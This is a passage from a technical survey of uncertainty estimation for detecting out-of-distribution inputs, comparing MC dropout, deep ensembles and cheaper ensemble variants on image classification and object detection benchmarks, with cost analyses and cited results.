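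A small T also makes the mutual information estimate too low on average. With T = 1, it is always zero. For larger T, the expected estimate is roughly (1 − 1/T) times the long-run value, which is about 80% at T = 5 and 95% at T = 20. The factor is similar for all inputs, so it hardly affects their ranking, but a developer who changes T should set the threshold again.

With fresh random masks, the detector can also accept a picture on one run and flag it on the next. Using the same T masks for every input makes the decision repeatable. The detector then works like an ensemble of T fixed subnetworks that share their weights.

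### Rejecting the classifier's own mistakes

Some of the early tests measured how well MC dropout detects misclassified in-distribution images. In this task, called selective classification, the system makes no prediction when its confidence is low. Coverage is the share of inputs it classifies, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, compared the softmax baseline with MC dropout on VGG-16, an older convolutional network. They applied dropout in the last fully connected layer and measured uncertainty as the variance of the top class's output across passes. The two methods gave nearly identical results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the softmax baseline was clearly better, with an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, compared with more than 20% for MC dropout.

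Variance may be a poor score when there are many classes. A small change δ in the gap between the top logit and the others changes the top probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.05 at p = 0.05. A picture whose probability is spread thinly over dozens of classes can therefore have a lower variance than one the classifier recognises with 90% confidence, a problem that predictive entropy does not have. Probability is often spread this thinly with 1,000 classes, but it cannot be with ten, where the top probability is always at least 0.1.

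*SelectiveNet* (2019) gives exact error rates for a test on CIFAR-10 with a dropout rate of 0.5 and 100 passes.

| Coverage | Error rate, softmax baseline | Error rate, MC dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.58% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.92% |
| 85% | 1.78% | 1.82% |

One hundred passes gave no improvement over one. This test also used variance, so it does not rule out a gain from entropy or mutual information. Abdelzad and colleagues cite Geifman and El-Yaniv for the claim that MC dropout performs similarly to the softmax baseline, but they omit the ImageNet result, where MC dropout did much worse.

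### Detecting OOD pictures

Berger and colleagues tested MC dropout on OOD inputs in 2021. They averaged the probabilities over the passes and used the largest mean probability as the score. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, MC dropout improved only marginally on the softmax baseline's AUROC of 93.9%.

Their tests on chest X-rays were harder. In the first, a network learned to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, and the OOD pictures showed fractures. In the second, it learned to tell lung opacity from fluid around the lungs, and the OOD pictures showed fractures or pneumonia. The table gives the average AUROC over three training runs.

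| OOD pictures | Softmax baseline | MC dropout | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures | 67.8 | 69.6 | 84.1 |
| Fractures or pneumonia | 45.8 | 51.9 | 86.2 |

MC dropout raised the AUROC over the baseline by 1.8 points in one test and 6.1 in the other. The larger gain has little practical value because it only moves the AUROC from below chance to just above it. The network was a wide residual network, which normally has dropout inside every block, so k is close to T. ODIN was better by 14 points in one test and 34 in the other, with k ≈ 3. The improvement came from its shift of the input, and temperature scaling alone did not help. ODIN was therefore the better use of extra computation on these X-rays, but its record on other networks is too uneven to expect the same result elsewhere.

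*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) included MC dropout in its medical benchmark, whose three parts cover cells from tumour tissue, instruments in gallbladder surgery and brain scans. MC dropout and the softmax baseline had almost the same AUROCs.

| ID data | Near-OOD, baseline | Near-OOD, MC dropout | Far-OOD, baseline | Far-OOD, MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | 55.90 | 55.76 | 80.91 | 80.87 |
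| Surgical instruments | 50.16 | 50.10 | 32.51 | 32.56 |
| Brain scans | 53.50 | 53.22 | 78.45 | 77.13 |

Simple algebra explains the agreement. This version of MC dropout switches off entries of the feature vector h just before the last layer, averages the logits over the passes and then applies the softmax. The last layer is linear, so with the usual rescaling the expected logits are

$$\mathbb{E}[Wh' + b] = W\,\mathbb{E}[h'] + b = Wh + b.$$

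These are the ordinary logits. As T grows, the score approaches the softmax baseline, and any remaining difference is sampling noise. The benchmark therefore shows that this low-compute version is pointless, but it provides little evidence about dropout in earlier layers.

Averaging probabilities instead of logits would give a different score, because the softmax is not linear. But every pass would still start from the same h, so late dropout cannot recover information that the features have already lost. In the surgical benchmark, pictures that the network labelled "grasper" got a mean probability of 79% if they were ID and 94% if they came from one of the OOD sets, whose features lay close to those of real graspers. Averaged over the three parts, near-OOD AUROC was 80.7% for ViM, which needs only one pass, 53.2% for the softmax baseline and 53.0% for MC dropout.

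### The number of classes

The most favourable recent results for MC dropout come from Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who ran 50 passes per picture and compared many scores with and without it. They measured AUGRC, the share of inputs that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. The table shows the number of OOD sets on which the best result with MC dropout beat the best result without it, and the AUGRC for finding misclassified ID pictures.

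| ID data | Classes | OOD sets where MC dropout won | AUGRC on ID pictures, without | AUGRC on ID pictures, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1 of 8 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100, grouped classes | 20 | 4 of 8 | 145.7 | 144.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4 of 8 | 54.4 | 52.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 8 of 8 | 97.1 | 91.4 |

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that MC dropout becomes more useful as the number of classes grows. The two ends of the table support this, but the middle rows, from 20 to 100 classes, show no trend. The datasets also differ in other ways too, not only in the number of classes.

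The size of the benefit is hard to judge. On Tiny ImageNet, MC dropout lowered the AUGRC by 1% to 3% on the OOD sets. These percentages understate the improvement in ranking, since even a perfect detector has an AUGRC above zero when the test contains OOD pictures. But the results with and without MC dropout could each use their own best score and training method, so the result with it might come from a network trained to predict its own errors and the result without it from a network trained to abstain. The difference therefore does not isolate the effect of the 50 passes, and the study did not measure their run time.

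Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also describe a 2023 study by Bungert and colleagues on four biomedical datasets. The largest mean probability from MC dropout was the best score on average, but results varied with the dataset and the type of shift, and none of the more elaborate scores consistently beat the softmax baseline.

The Tiny ImageNet results are a reason to test MC dropout on classifiers with hundreds of classes, but they do not show that it would beat the softmax baseline by enough to justify up to 50 forward passes per input.

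### Regression and object detection

MC dropout is easier to justify in tasks that have no softmax baseline. A regression network outputs a number, such as a temperature or a distance, with no probability attached. The variance of the outputs across T dropout passes gives a measure of uncertainty that a single ordinary pass does not.

Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated this on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks on the earlier part of the record and tested them far beyond it. The predicted values were implausible with or without dropout at test time, but only MC dropout indicated that they were unreliable, because its predictions varied widely between passes.

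Object detection, which means finding and labelling every object in a picture, is another candidate. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, compared MC dropout with a variant that drops whole blocks of a residual network. A residual block adds a correction F(x) to its input x. Stochastic depth randomly leaves the correction out:

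$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \frac{b}{\rho} F(x), \qquad b = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } \rho \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The variant suits modern networks that have residual blocks but no dropout layers, though the developer still has to prepare the network for it. Müller and colleagues fine-tuned their networks for 12 to 20 rounds with the random layers active, and found that with minimal fine-tuning the networks tolerated drop rates of only about 1%.

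The experiments used COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes, and three object-detection networks. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) and AUARC. mAP measures how accurately a network locates and labels objects. AUARC measures how accurate the remaining detections are as the system rejects the most uncertain ones. Higher is better for both.

| Network | mAP, MC dropout | mAP, stochastic depth | AUARC, MC dropout | AUARC, stochastic depth |
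|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 | 0.266 | 0.680 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | 0.505 | 0.496 | 0.668 | 0.778 |
| RT-DETRx | 0.484 | 0.463 | 0.726 | 0.784 |

Stochastic depth loses a little accuracy but ranks its mistakes better. Part of the difference may come from the settings, because each row uses each method's best configuration. On two of the networks, the methods used different confidence thresholds for discarding weak detections, and this threshold affected the balance between mAP and AUARC more than any other setting. More importantly, the comparison includes no single-pass network, so it doesn't show whether 20 passes are better than one.

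Varying the number of passes between 5 and 20 had only a minor effect. If that holds for another network, a developer could use 5 passes instead of 20 and save three quarters of the computation. The supplement to *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* states that latency grows linearly with the number of passes, which makes real-time use difficult, but gives no measured times. Unlike classification, object detection also requires matching the results before averaging them, because each pass can produce different boxes for the same object.

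In principle, a dropped block needs no computation. At a drop rate of 20%, 20 passes would take as much work as 16 if every block were eligible to be dropped. The published algorithm saves no work, because it computes every block and then multiplies the outputs of the dropped ones by zero. Skipping the work is also awkward when all copies share a batch, because each copy drops different blocks.

In the supplement, MC dropout in a single late layer of the part under test gave a higher average AUARC than in a single early layer on YOLOv8x (0.824 against 0.725) and RT-DETRx (0.894 against 0.822). With Faster R-CNN, the early layer scored slightly higher. Late placement also reduces f, although the layers that predict the boxes come even later and must still run T times.

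Müller and colleagues also tested the networks on drawings, cartoons and tattoos of the same kinds of objects. With MC dropout, the mAP of YOLOv8x fell from 0.499 on ordinary photographs to 0.156 on tattoos, while its average entropy rose by only 22%. Entropy nearly doubled on Faster R-CNN. Entropy is defined differently for the two networks, so the increases are not directly comparable, but a 22% rise is a weak warning when mAP has fallen by more than two thirds.

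### Do the passes sample from a posterior?

Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty depends on the Bayesian interpretation, which researchers dispute. One objection is that the KL term in step 2 of the derivation is not finite. Under dropout, a weight is either zero or its learned value, but the usual prior is a continuous bell curve, which gives any exact value a probability of zero. Müller and colleagues concede that the term is ill-posed for stochastic depth and treat weight decay as a practical substitute. The link to Bayesian inference is therefore approximate even before training.

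Another objection concerns the amount of data. Take a single weight with learned value m that dropout keeps with probability ρ. With the usual rescaling, its mean is m and its standard deviation is

$$|m| \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

At ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation of dropout's distribution over a weight equals the size of the weight, whether the network was trained on a thousand examples or a billion. A true posterior for a weight that the data determines would narrow with more examples. The developer sets the width of dropout's distribution by choosing ρ, usually to improve classification accuracy rather than to represent uncertainty about the weight.

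The network's output can vary more usefully across passes than its individual weights do. Dropout trains a network to give the right answer under every mask, so the passes tend to agree on familiar inputs, but nothing trains them to agree on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement between passes can therefore help detect OOD inputs even if it is not a correct measure of epistemic uncertainty.

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2026) compared MC dropout with Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, which have a firmer probabilistic basis, and found that MC dropout does not reliably reflect the true uncertainty. This matters for applications that need the size of the uncertainty, such as an error bar on a predicted dose. OOD detection only requires that OOD inputs receive higher uncertainty than in-distribution inputs, so poor error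 bars do not by themselves make MC dropout a poor detector.

MC dropout can also rank inputs wrongly when they are far from the training data. Abdelzad and colleagues argue that uncertainty methods are good at finding inputs near the boundary between classes but less effective for inputs far from all classes. The geometry of ReLU networks supports this argument. Each pass runs a smaller ReLU network, whose logits also become linear in t when an input is multiplied by a large factor t. Suppose class 1's logit exceeds class 2's by 0.2t in one pass and by 0.05t in another. At t = 100, both passes give class 1 a probability above 99%, so predictive entropy and mutual information are both close to zero. At large t, mutual information is high only if some dropout masks change which class has the largest logit. If none do, MC dropout uses T times the computation of the softmax baseline and accepts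 the distant input just as confidently.

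## Deep ensembles: running several trained networks

Unlike MC dropout, a deep ensemble trains M networks separately and runs all of them on every input. Each network computes its own features from the first layer, so k = M and there is no saving like the one from late dropout.

### The method

Developers had long combined networks to improve accuracy. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed using deep ensembles to estimate uncertainty. They presented the method as a simpler, non-Bayesian alternative to approximate Bayesian methods and compared the two approaches on classification and regression tasks.

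The developer trains M networks of the same design on the same data. Each starts from different random weights and sees the training images in a different order. At run time, the system averages the networks' class probabilities, as MC dropout averages those from its passes, and can use the highest average as the detection score.

The 2016 method requires the training loss to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is a proper scoring rule. The paper also tested adversarial training, which adds slightly altered inputs to the training data, but the later studies in this chapter use ensembles without it.

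The training loss has many separate minima, so networks trained from different random starts can end up in different ones. These networks can classify ID pictures equally well and still react differently to OOD pictures. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five DenseNet-121s on ImageNet, with classification accuracies between 74.25% and 74.46%. On iNaturalist pictures, FPR95 with the energy score ranged from 52.9% to 60.9% across the five networks. With RankFeat, a 2022 detector that removes the dominant component of the features before computing the logits, it ranged from 46.6% to 84.7%.

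### Training, memory and arithmetic

Training, stored weights and run-time arithmetic all grow in proportion to M. The table applies this to ResNet-50, which has 25,557,032 parameters. The training row uses the estimate of about 48 hours to train each ImageNet network from *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022).

| | One ResNet-50 | Five ResNet-50s |
|---|---|---|
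| Parameters | 25.6 million | 127.8 million |
| Weights at four bytes each | 102 MB | 511 MB |
| Weights at two bytes each | 51 MB | 256 MB |
| Arithmetic per picture | 8.2 billion FLOPs | 41 billion FLOPs |
| Training, at 48 hours per network | 48 hours | 240 hours |

Half a gigabyte is small for a data-centre GPU but can be too much for a phone or a camera. Activations need not add to it, because a program can run the members one after another and reuse the same temporary memory.

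Unlike ODIN or a post-hoc score, an ensemble requires the training data and the means to train on it. A developer who has only the finished classifier can't train four more like it, but could use a public network with the same classes as another member.

An ensemble also classifies more accurately than a single network. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes. The networks had an average error rate of 19.0% individually and 16.3% as an ensemble. ODIN and the post-hoc scores leave the class labels unchanged, so they don't improve accuracy. If an operator already runs an ensemble for its accuracy, using it for detection adds almost no computation.

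### Latency and energy

The members don't depend on one another, so five GPUs can run one member each. If a pass takes 10 milliseconds on a GPU that draws 300 watts, it uses 3 joules. Running five passes in a row on one GPU takes 50 milliseconds and uses 15 joules. With five GPUs, the answer is ready after about 10 milliseconds, plus the time to distribute the picture and collect the outputs, but the GPUs still use 15 joules in total.

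A single GPU with idle capacity can save some energy by running the members together. Suppose it draws 100 of its 300 watts when idle, so that each pass uses 2 joules on top of 1 joule of idle energy. If all five members finish together in 12 milliseconds, the GPU uses 1.2 + 10 = 11.2 joules, which is 3.7 times the energy of one pass instead of five times. A GPU that is already busy gets no such saving, because the saving comes only from sharing the idle energy.

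An ensemble is at a disadvantage to MC dropout on small batches, because its members do not share weights. Reading the 511 megabytes of weights in five ResNet-50s once per batch takes about half a millisecond on a GPU with a memory bandwidth of one terabyte per second. In a batch of 100 pictures, this comes to about five microseconds per picture.

### Detection with five ResNet-50s

Early evidence for ensembles was more about the quality of their probabilities than about detection. Abe and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues as showing that deep ensembles keep their accuracy and calibration better than other methods when test data shifts away from the training data. This makes ensembles more promising for detection, but accuracy and calibration do not measure how well a score separates ID from OOD inputs.

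Xia and Bouganis measured this on nine OOD sets, which included new object classes, textures, medical images and random noise. The table gives the average over the nine sets, and the AUROC on a near-OOD set of ImageNet classes that resemble the 200 training classes. The single-network rows show the average of the five ensemble members.

| Networks | Score | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC |
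|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Softmax baseline | 84.47 | 66.55 | 77.56 |
| One | Entropy | 85.98 | 62.12 | 78.18 |
| One | Energy | 88.56 | 47.71 | 75.96 |
| Five | Softmax baseline on the mean probabilities | 86.67 | 63.53 | 79.28 |
| Five | Entropy of the mean probabilities | 88.21 | 57.97 | 79.70 |
| Five | Average of the members' entropies | 88.07 | 57.48 | 79.75 |
| Five | Mutual information | 83.46 | 78.84 | 77.94 |
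| Five | Average of the members' energies | 90.16 | 43.38 | 77.60 |

Adding four networks to the softmax baseline lowers its FPR95 by 3.0 points, whereas switching a single network from the softmax baseline to the energy score lowers it by 18.8 points and leaves k at about 1. On average, one network with the energy score therefore has a lower FPR95 than five with the softmax score, and it uses a fifth of the computation.

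Averaging the energy score over the five members gives the best overall result, improving AUROC by 1.6 points and FPR95 by 4.3 points over the energy score on one network. Xia and Bouganis expect other good scores to gain about as much. If so, the developer should choose a good one-pass score before deciding whether to add networks.

On near-OOD images, the best ensemble score beats the best single-network score by 1.6 points of AUROC. The averaged energy score does no better on these images than the softmax baseline on one network.

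The choice of score matters even more on a transformer that Fang and colleagues trained on ImageNet. Averaged over four OOD sets, a second network raised the AUROC of the energy score from 73.9% to 79.3%. The softmax baseline reached 83.6% with one network and 84.8% with two.

### Disagreement between members

In the ResNet-50 tests, mutual information, which measures disagreement between an ensemble's members, had the worst averages of all the scores in the table. On iNaturalist pictures, its FPR95 was 90.1%, compared with 59.2% for the entropy of a single network. Xia and Bouganis report losses of 30 to 40 percentage points on some of their OOD sets. These results suggest that ensembles don't succeed mainly for the reason commonly given, which is that their members agree on familiar inputs, where the training data constrains them, and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If that were the main reason,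 mutual information should be a good detection score.

Mutual information fails when each member's own prediction is uncertain. Suppose two members are given an ID picture of a dog and assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to its breed, with the rest on one similar breed. The entropy of the mean is 0.61 and the average entropy is 0.51, so mutual information is 0.10. For an unfamiliar object, suppose both members spread their probability evenly over ten classes. Each has an entropy of 2.30, and so does the mean, so mutual information is zero. The entropy of the mean correctly ranks the object as less familiar than the dog, but mutual information reverses the order.

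Most OOD pictures in the study had high average entropy and low mutual information. The exception was ImageNet-O, whose pictures were chosen because a ResNet had classified them with high confidence. Mutual information was the best score on this set, probably because the ensemble members were also more confident, which left them more room to disagree. Disagreement may help detect inputs that fool individual networks, but these are only some of the inputs a detector receives.

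Abe and colleagues tested the same explanation differently. They measured disagreement by the variance of the members' probabilities and compared ordinary test pictures with shifted ones, which showed the same classes but came from new collections or had artificial corruptions. Variance was higher on the shifted pictures, but the difference almost disappeared when they compared pictures on which the members had the same average uncertainty. The remaining difference was at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant in all the ensembles they tested, ten on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet.

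For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process, which allows exact Bayesian inference, to 25 points from part of a line. Its posterior variance was much higher outside that part, even for points with the same level of noise. The ensembles did not behave this way, so a developer should be cautious about treating disagreement among their members as epistemic uncertainty.

### Why averaging helps

Xia and Bouganis offer a simpler explanation. Each member's score defines a detector, and the detectors make different mistakes. Averaging the scores cancels some of these mistakes, but not those that all the members share. Suppose one member gives an ID picture a score of 0.9 and an OOD picture 0.3, while another gives them 0.5 and 0.6. The second member ranks the pictures in the wrong order, but the average scores, 0.70 and 0.45, rank them correctly.

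They support this with an inequality. Suppose a detector turns its score into a probability that the input is OOD, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct answer. The negative logarithm is convex, so the loss of the average is never greater than the average of the losses:

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m\right) \le -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log q_m,$$

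where q_m is member m's probability for the correct answer. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.3, the left side is 0.51 and the right side is 0.65.

The inequality compares the ensemble with its average member, and doesn't guarantee that the ensemble will beat its best member or that AUROC will improve. When Fang and colleagues combined a ResNet-18 with a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's FPR95 on house numbers was 27.5% with the energy score, far better than the ResNet-18's 62.7% but worse than the WRN-28-10's 21.9%.

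A developer who trains several networks could therefore keep only the best one and run it with k = 1. Averaged over four OOD sets, the best of the five DenseNet-121s had an FPR95 of 54.2% with the energy score, while an average one had 56.2% and a random pair had 52.7%. Choosing the best network thus gave more than half the gain of a second pass without adding run time. But this choice used the test results. In practice, the developer would need OOD validation data like the inputs the system will receive. The best network can also change with the data. With RankFeat, one network was best on two of the four sets and another on the other two.

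The order of averaging and scoring also matters. Xia and Bouganis compute each member's energy and average the results, whereas Fang and colleagues average the logits and then compute one score. If two members have logits (4, 0) and (0, 4), each has an energy score of 4.02, so the average score is 4.02. The average logits are (2, 2), which have an energy score of 2.69. Disagreement between members about the class therefore lowers the score only when the logits are averaged. Neither study compares the two versions on the same networks.

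### Diminishing returns from more networks

The benefit of additional members shrinks in a predictable way. The Brier score measures the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. Abe and colleagues give an exact identity for it:

$$\text{Brier score of ensemble} = \text{average Brier score of members} - V,$$

where V is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the classes. Suppose two members give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, with an average of 0.26. The mean probability is 0.7, so the ensemble's Brier score is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The difference of 0.08 is the variance, 0.04 for each class.

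If v is the variance across infinitely many independently trained networks, the expected variance among M of them is

$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)v.$$

Two networks therefore give half the improvement of an infinite ensemble, five give 80%, ten 90% and twenty 95%. The formula is exact only for the Brier score, but other measures can follow a similar pattern.

Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, trained each of their networks 30 times and formed ensembles of up to 20. The table shows their results for a WRN-16-4, a small wide residual network, on ordinary CIFAR-100 test pictures. Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability the ensemble assigns to the correct class, so values closer to zero are better. The last two columns give each ensemble's share of the improvement from 1 to 20 networks, first as measured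 and then as the formula predicts.

| M | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | Measured share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6% | −1.022 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 76.1% | −0.885 | 51% | 53% |
| 5 | 78.2% | −0.799 | 84% | 84% |
| 10 | 78.8% | −0.770 | 94% | 95% |
| 20 | 79.2% | −0.755 | 100% | 100% |

The formula fits closely. Going from 10 to 20 networks doubles the computation and raises accuracy by 0.4 points.

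These figures are for in-distribution images. For out-of-distribution detection, Fang and colleagues tested ensembles of one to four DenseNet-121s. The table gives FPR95 averaged over iNaturalist, textures and two scene datasets.

| M | Softmax baseline | Energy | RankFeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.0 | 56.2 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 64.6 | 52.7 | 44.3 |
| 3 | 64.0 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| 4 | 63.9 | 50.7 | 37.7 |

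With the energy score, the second, third and fourth networks lower FPR95 by 3.5, 1.4 and 0.7 points. These reductions are close to the 6:2:1 ratio that the formula predicts. If the pattern continued, an unlimited number of further networks would lower FPR95 by only about two more points, to about 49%.

RankFeat gains much more, and adding a fourth network still lowers its FPR95 by nearly four points. Its results vary widely between single networks, so averaging has more variation to remove. On iNaturalist, the standard deviation of its FPR95 fell from 14.0 points for single networks to 5.4 for ensembles of four. Fang and colleagues suggest that detectors that work on features gain more because features hold more varied information than logits.

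### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

Each member of a deep ensemble has one fixed set of weights. Jordahn and colleagues tested whether ensembles improve if each member instead has a probability distribution over weights, centred on or near its trained values. One method, SWAG, estimates the distribution from the weights the network passes through during further training. Another, the last-layer Laplace approximation, fits a bell curve to the weights of the last layer only.

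Each ensemble used 200 sampled sets of weights, divided among its members. A SWAG ensemble of 20 networks therefore runs 10 versions of each and has a k of at least 200, compared with 20 for a plain ensemble. The last-layer method needs far less computation because each member repeats only its last layer, as with late dropout.

With few members, the Bayesian ensembles generally did better on ID log-likelihood and OOD AUROC. With 10 or more, the plain ensembles had better ID log-likelihood in almost every case, and the Bayesian ones kept only a very small lead in AUROC. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, narrowing the distributions almost always improved the log-likelihood of the Bayesian ensembles, which suggests that the distributions were too wide to combine well. For a large ensemble, such a small gain in detection hardly justifies 200 passes. The last-layer method is more attractive when a system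 has memory for only one or two networks, and Jordahn and colleagues recommend considering it in that case.

In the same experiments, two plain networks did better than one network with MC dropout in every test except the one with a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The five tests covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, film reviews and molecules. On CIFAR-100, the two plain networks had a log-likelihood of −0.885, compared with −0.942 for MC dropout. With 200 dropout samples, k can approach 200, compared with 2 for the pair. The tests measured how well the methods predict on familiar data, so they do not show which method detects OOD inputs better.

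### One larger network

A developer who has enough compute for M passes could instead train one larger network and run it once. Abe and colleagues argue that such a network can reproduce the benefits of an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider residual network on CIFAR-10. The two had nearly equal Brier scores, about 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same classes.

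They then calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18 for each picture. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary test set and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as the correlation between two ensembles or two single networks of equal performance. The two systems therefore helped mostly on the same pictures.

Another test used 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. Among single networks, the error rate on ordinary pictures predicts the error rate on shifted pictures well. Ensembles of four followed the same relation, and the coefficients of their trend lines differed from those for single networks by at most 1%. An ensemble was therefore no more robust to the shift than a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures. Combining networks of different designs did not change this.

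The comparison holds predictive performance fixed but lets parameters and computation vary. It therefore shows that an ensemble has no special advantage over an equally accurate network, without showing which of the two takes less computation. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and that the choice may depend on the computing budget. The shifted images also belonged to known classes, so the tests do not cover detecting new ones.

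Fang and colleagues did test detection, using models with roughly equal numbers of parameters. On ImageNet, three DenseNet-121s have 23.9 million parameters in total and one ResNet-50 has 25.6 million. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the same four OOD sets as before. It includes a column for one DenseNet-121 to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the ensemble.

| Detector | One ResNet-50 | One DenseNet-121 | Three DenseNet-121s |
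|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 67.1 | 67.0 | 64.1 |
| ODIN | 58.4 | 57.2 | 53.2 |
| Energy | 57.9 | 56.2 | 51.3 |
| GradNorm | 63.4 | 71.7 | 67.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.2 | 78.4 | 72.6 |
| RankFeat | 79.9 | 55.4 | 41.2 |

The ensemble of three DenseNets beats the ResNet-50 with every detector except GradNorm, but part of its advantage comes from the architecture rather than from ensembling. With RankFeat, one DenseNet-121 beats the ResNet-50 by 24.5 points, and the other two networks add 14.2. With GradNorm, the ensemble improves on one DenseNet-121 by 4.0 points but still does worse than the ResNet-50.

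The result on CIFAR-10 was the opposite. Three ResNet-18s together have 33.5 million parameters, and one WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million. Averaged over five OOD sets, the energy score had an FPR95 of 41.2% with the three ResNets and 30.9% with the single network. The single network also did better on average with the softmax baseline, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours. Its lead came mainly from house numbers and one set of scenes. On textures and another set of scenes, the two were nearly equal with the energy score.

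Networks with the same number of parameters can require different amounts of computation, because a convolution uses each weight at many positions in the image. The figures below are approximate counts of the multiply-adds in the layers.

| Test | Ensemble | Single network | System with lower FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 8.6 billion MACs | 4.1 billion MACs | Ensemble, for five of six detectors |
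| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 billion MACs | 5.2 billion MACs | Single network, for all five detectors |

On ImageNet, the ensemble does about twice as much arithmetic as the single network it is compared with, while on CIFAR-10 the single network does about three times as much as the ensemble. The system that used more computation usually performed better, so these results do not show that either approach makes better use of a fixed amount of computation.

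A fairer test would compare an ensemble with a single wider network of the same design. The arithmetic in a convolution is proportional to the number of input channels times the number of output channels, so a network twice as wide needs about four times as much. An ensemble of four should be compared with one network of twice the width, and an ensemble of five with one about 2.2 times as wide. The number of weights grows in the same way, so memory use would be roughly equal too. Each system should use the detection score that works best for it, since changing the score affected the ResNet-50 results more than adding four networks did.

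## Ways to make dropout sampling and ensembles cheaper

A deep ensemble multiplies training, memory and arithmetic by M, and MC dropout multiplies arithmetic by up to T. Developers can reduce this overhead by sharing weights between members, running extra members only for doubtful inputs, replacing the samples with a single pass, or using better hardware and software to run the same operations faster. Few methods reduce training, memory and arithmetic all at once.

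### Sub-ensembles with a common trunk

A sub-ensemble has one copy of the early layers (the trunk) and M copies of the later layers (the heads). In *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification*, Valdenegro-Toro (2019) trained one network, froze its trunk and trained more heads on it, each from a new random start. The trunk runs once per picture, so k follows the formula for late dropout, with M heads in place of T passes and f as the share of the network's arithmetic in one head. ResNet-20, a small network for CIFAR pictures, has three stages with roughly equal arithmetic. If each head contains the last stage, f is about 1/3, and five heads give k = 2/3 + 5/3 = 2.3, compared with 5 for a full ensemble of five networks.

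The system needs less memory because it stores the trunk's weights only once. Training also takes less computation, since the later heads need no backward pass through the trunk. If a backward pass takes twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, training one more head with f = 1/3 takes the equivalent of 2/3 + 1 = 1.67 forward passes per picture instead of 3.

Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on pictures of house numbers, used CIFAR-10 as OOD data and scored each picture by the entropy of the mean probabilities. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

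| Members | Sub-ensemble | Full ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5 | 78.7 |
| 5 | 95.7 | 98.6 |
| 10 | 97.1 | 99.4 |
| 15 | 97.3 | 99.6 |

With five members, the sub-ensemble ranks 4.3% of pairs in the wrong order, three times as many as the full ensemble. Even with 15 heads, it does worse than five full networks. The first row should compare two ordinary single networks, so its 13-point gap suggests that training runs differed widely. The exact figures are therefore not very reliable.

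The position of the split affects both the computation saved and the quality of the predictions. On the house-number network, the smallest heads needed up to 15 times less arithmetic than a full ensemble, but they hardly improved the log-likelihood over a single network. In ten repetitions, trunks from less accurate networks consistently produced less accurate sub-ensembles, because averaging the heads cannot cancel errors that come from the shared trunk.

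### BatchEnsemble

BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba (2020) introduced in *BatchEnsemble*, shares every large weight matrix. Member i has two short vectors, r_i and s_i, which rescale the inputs and outputs of a layer. Its weight matrix is

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^{\top}),$$

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. The program never has to build W_i. It multiplies the layer's input by one vector, applies the shared W and multiplies the result by the other vector.

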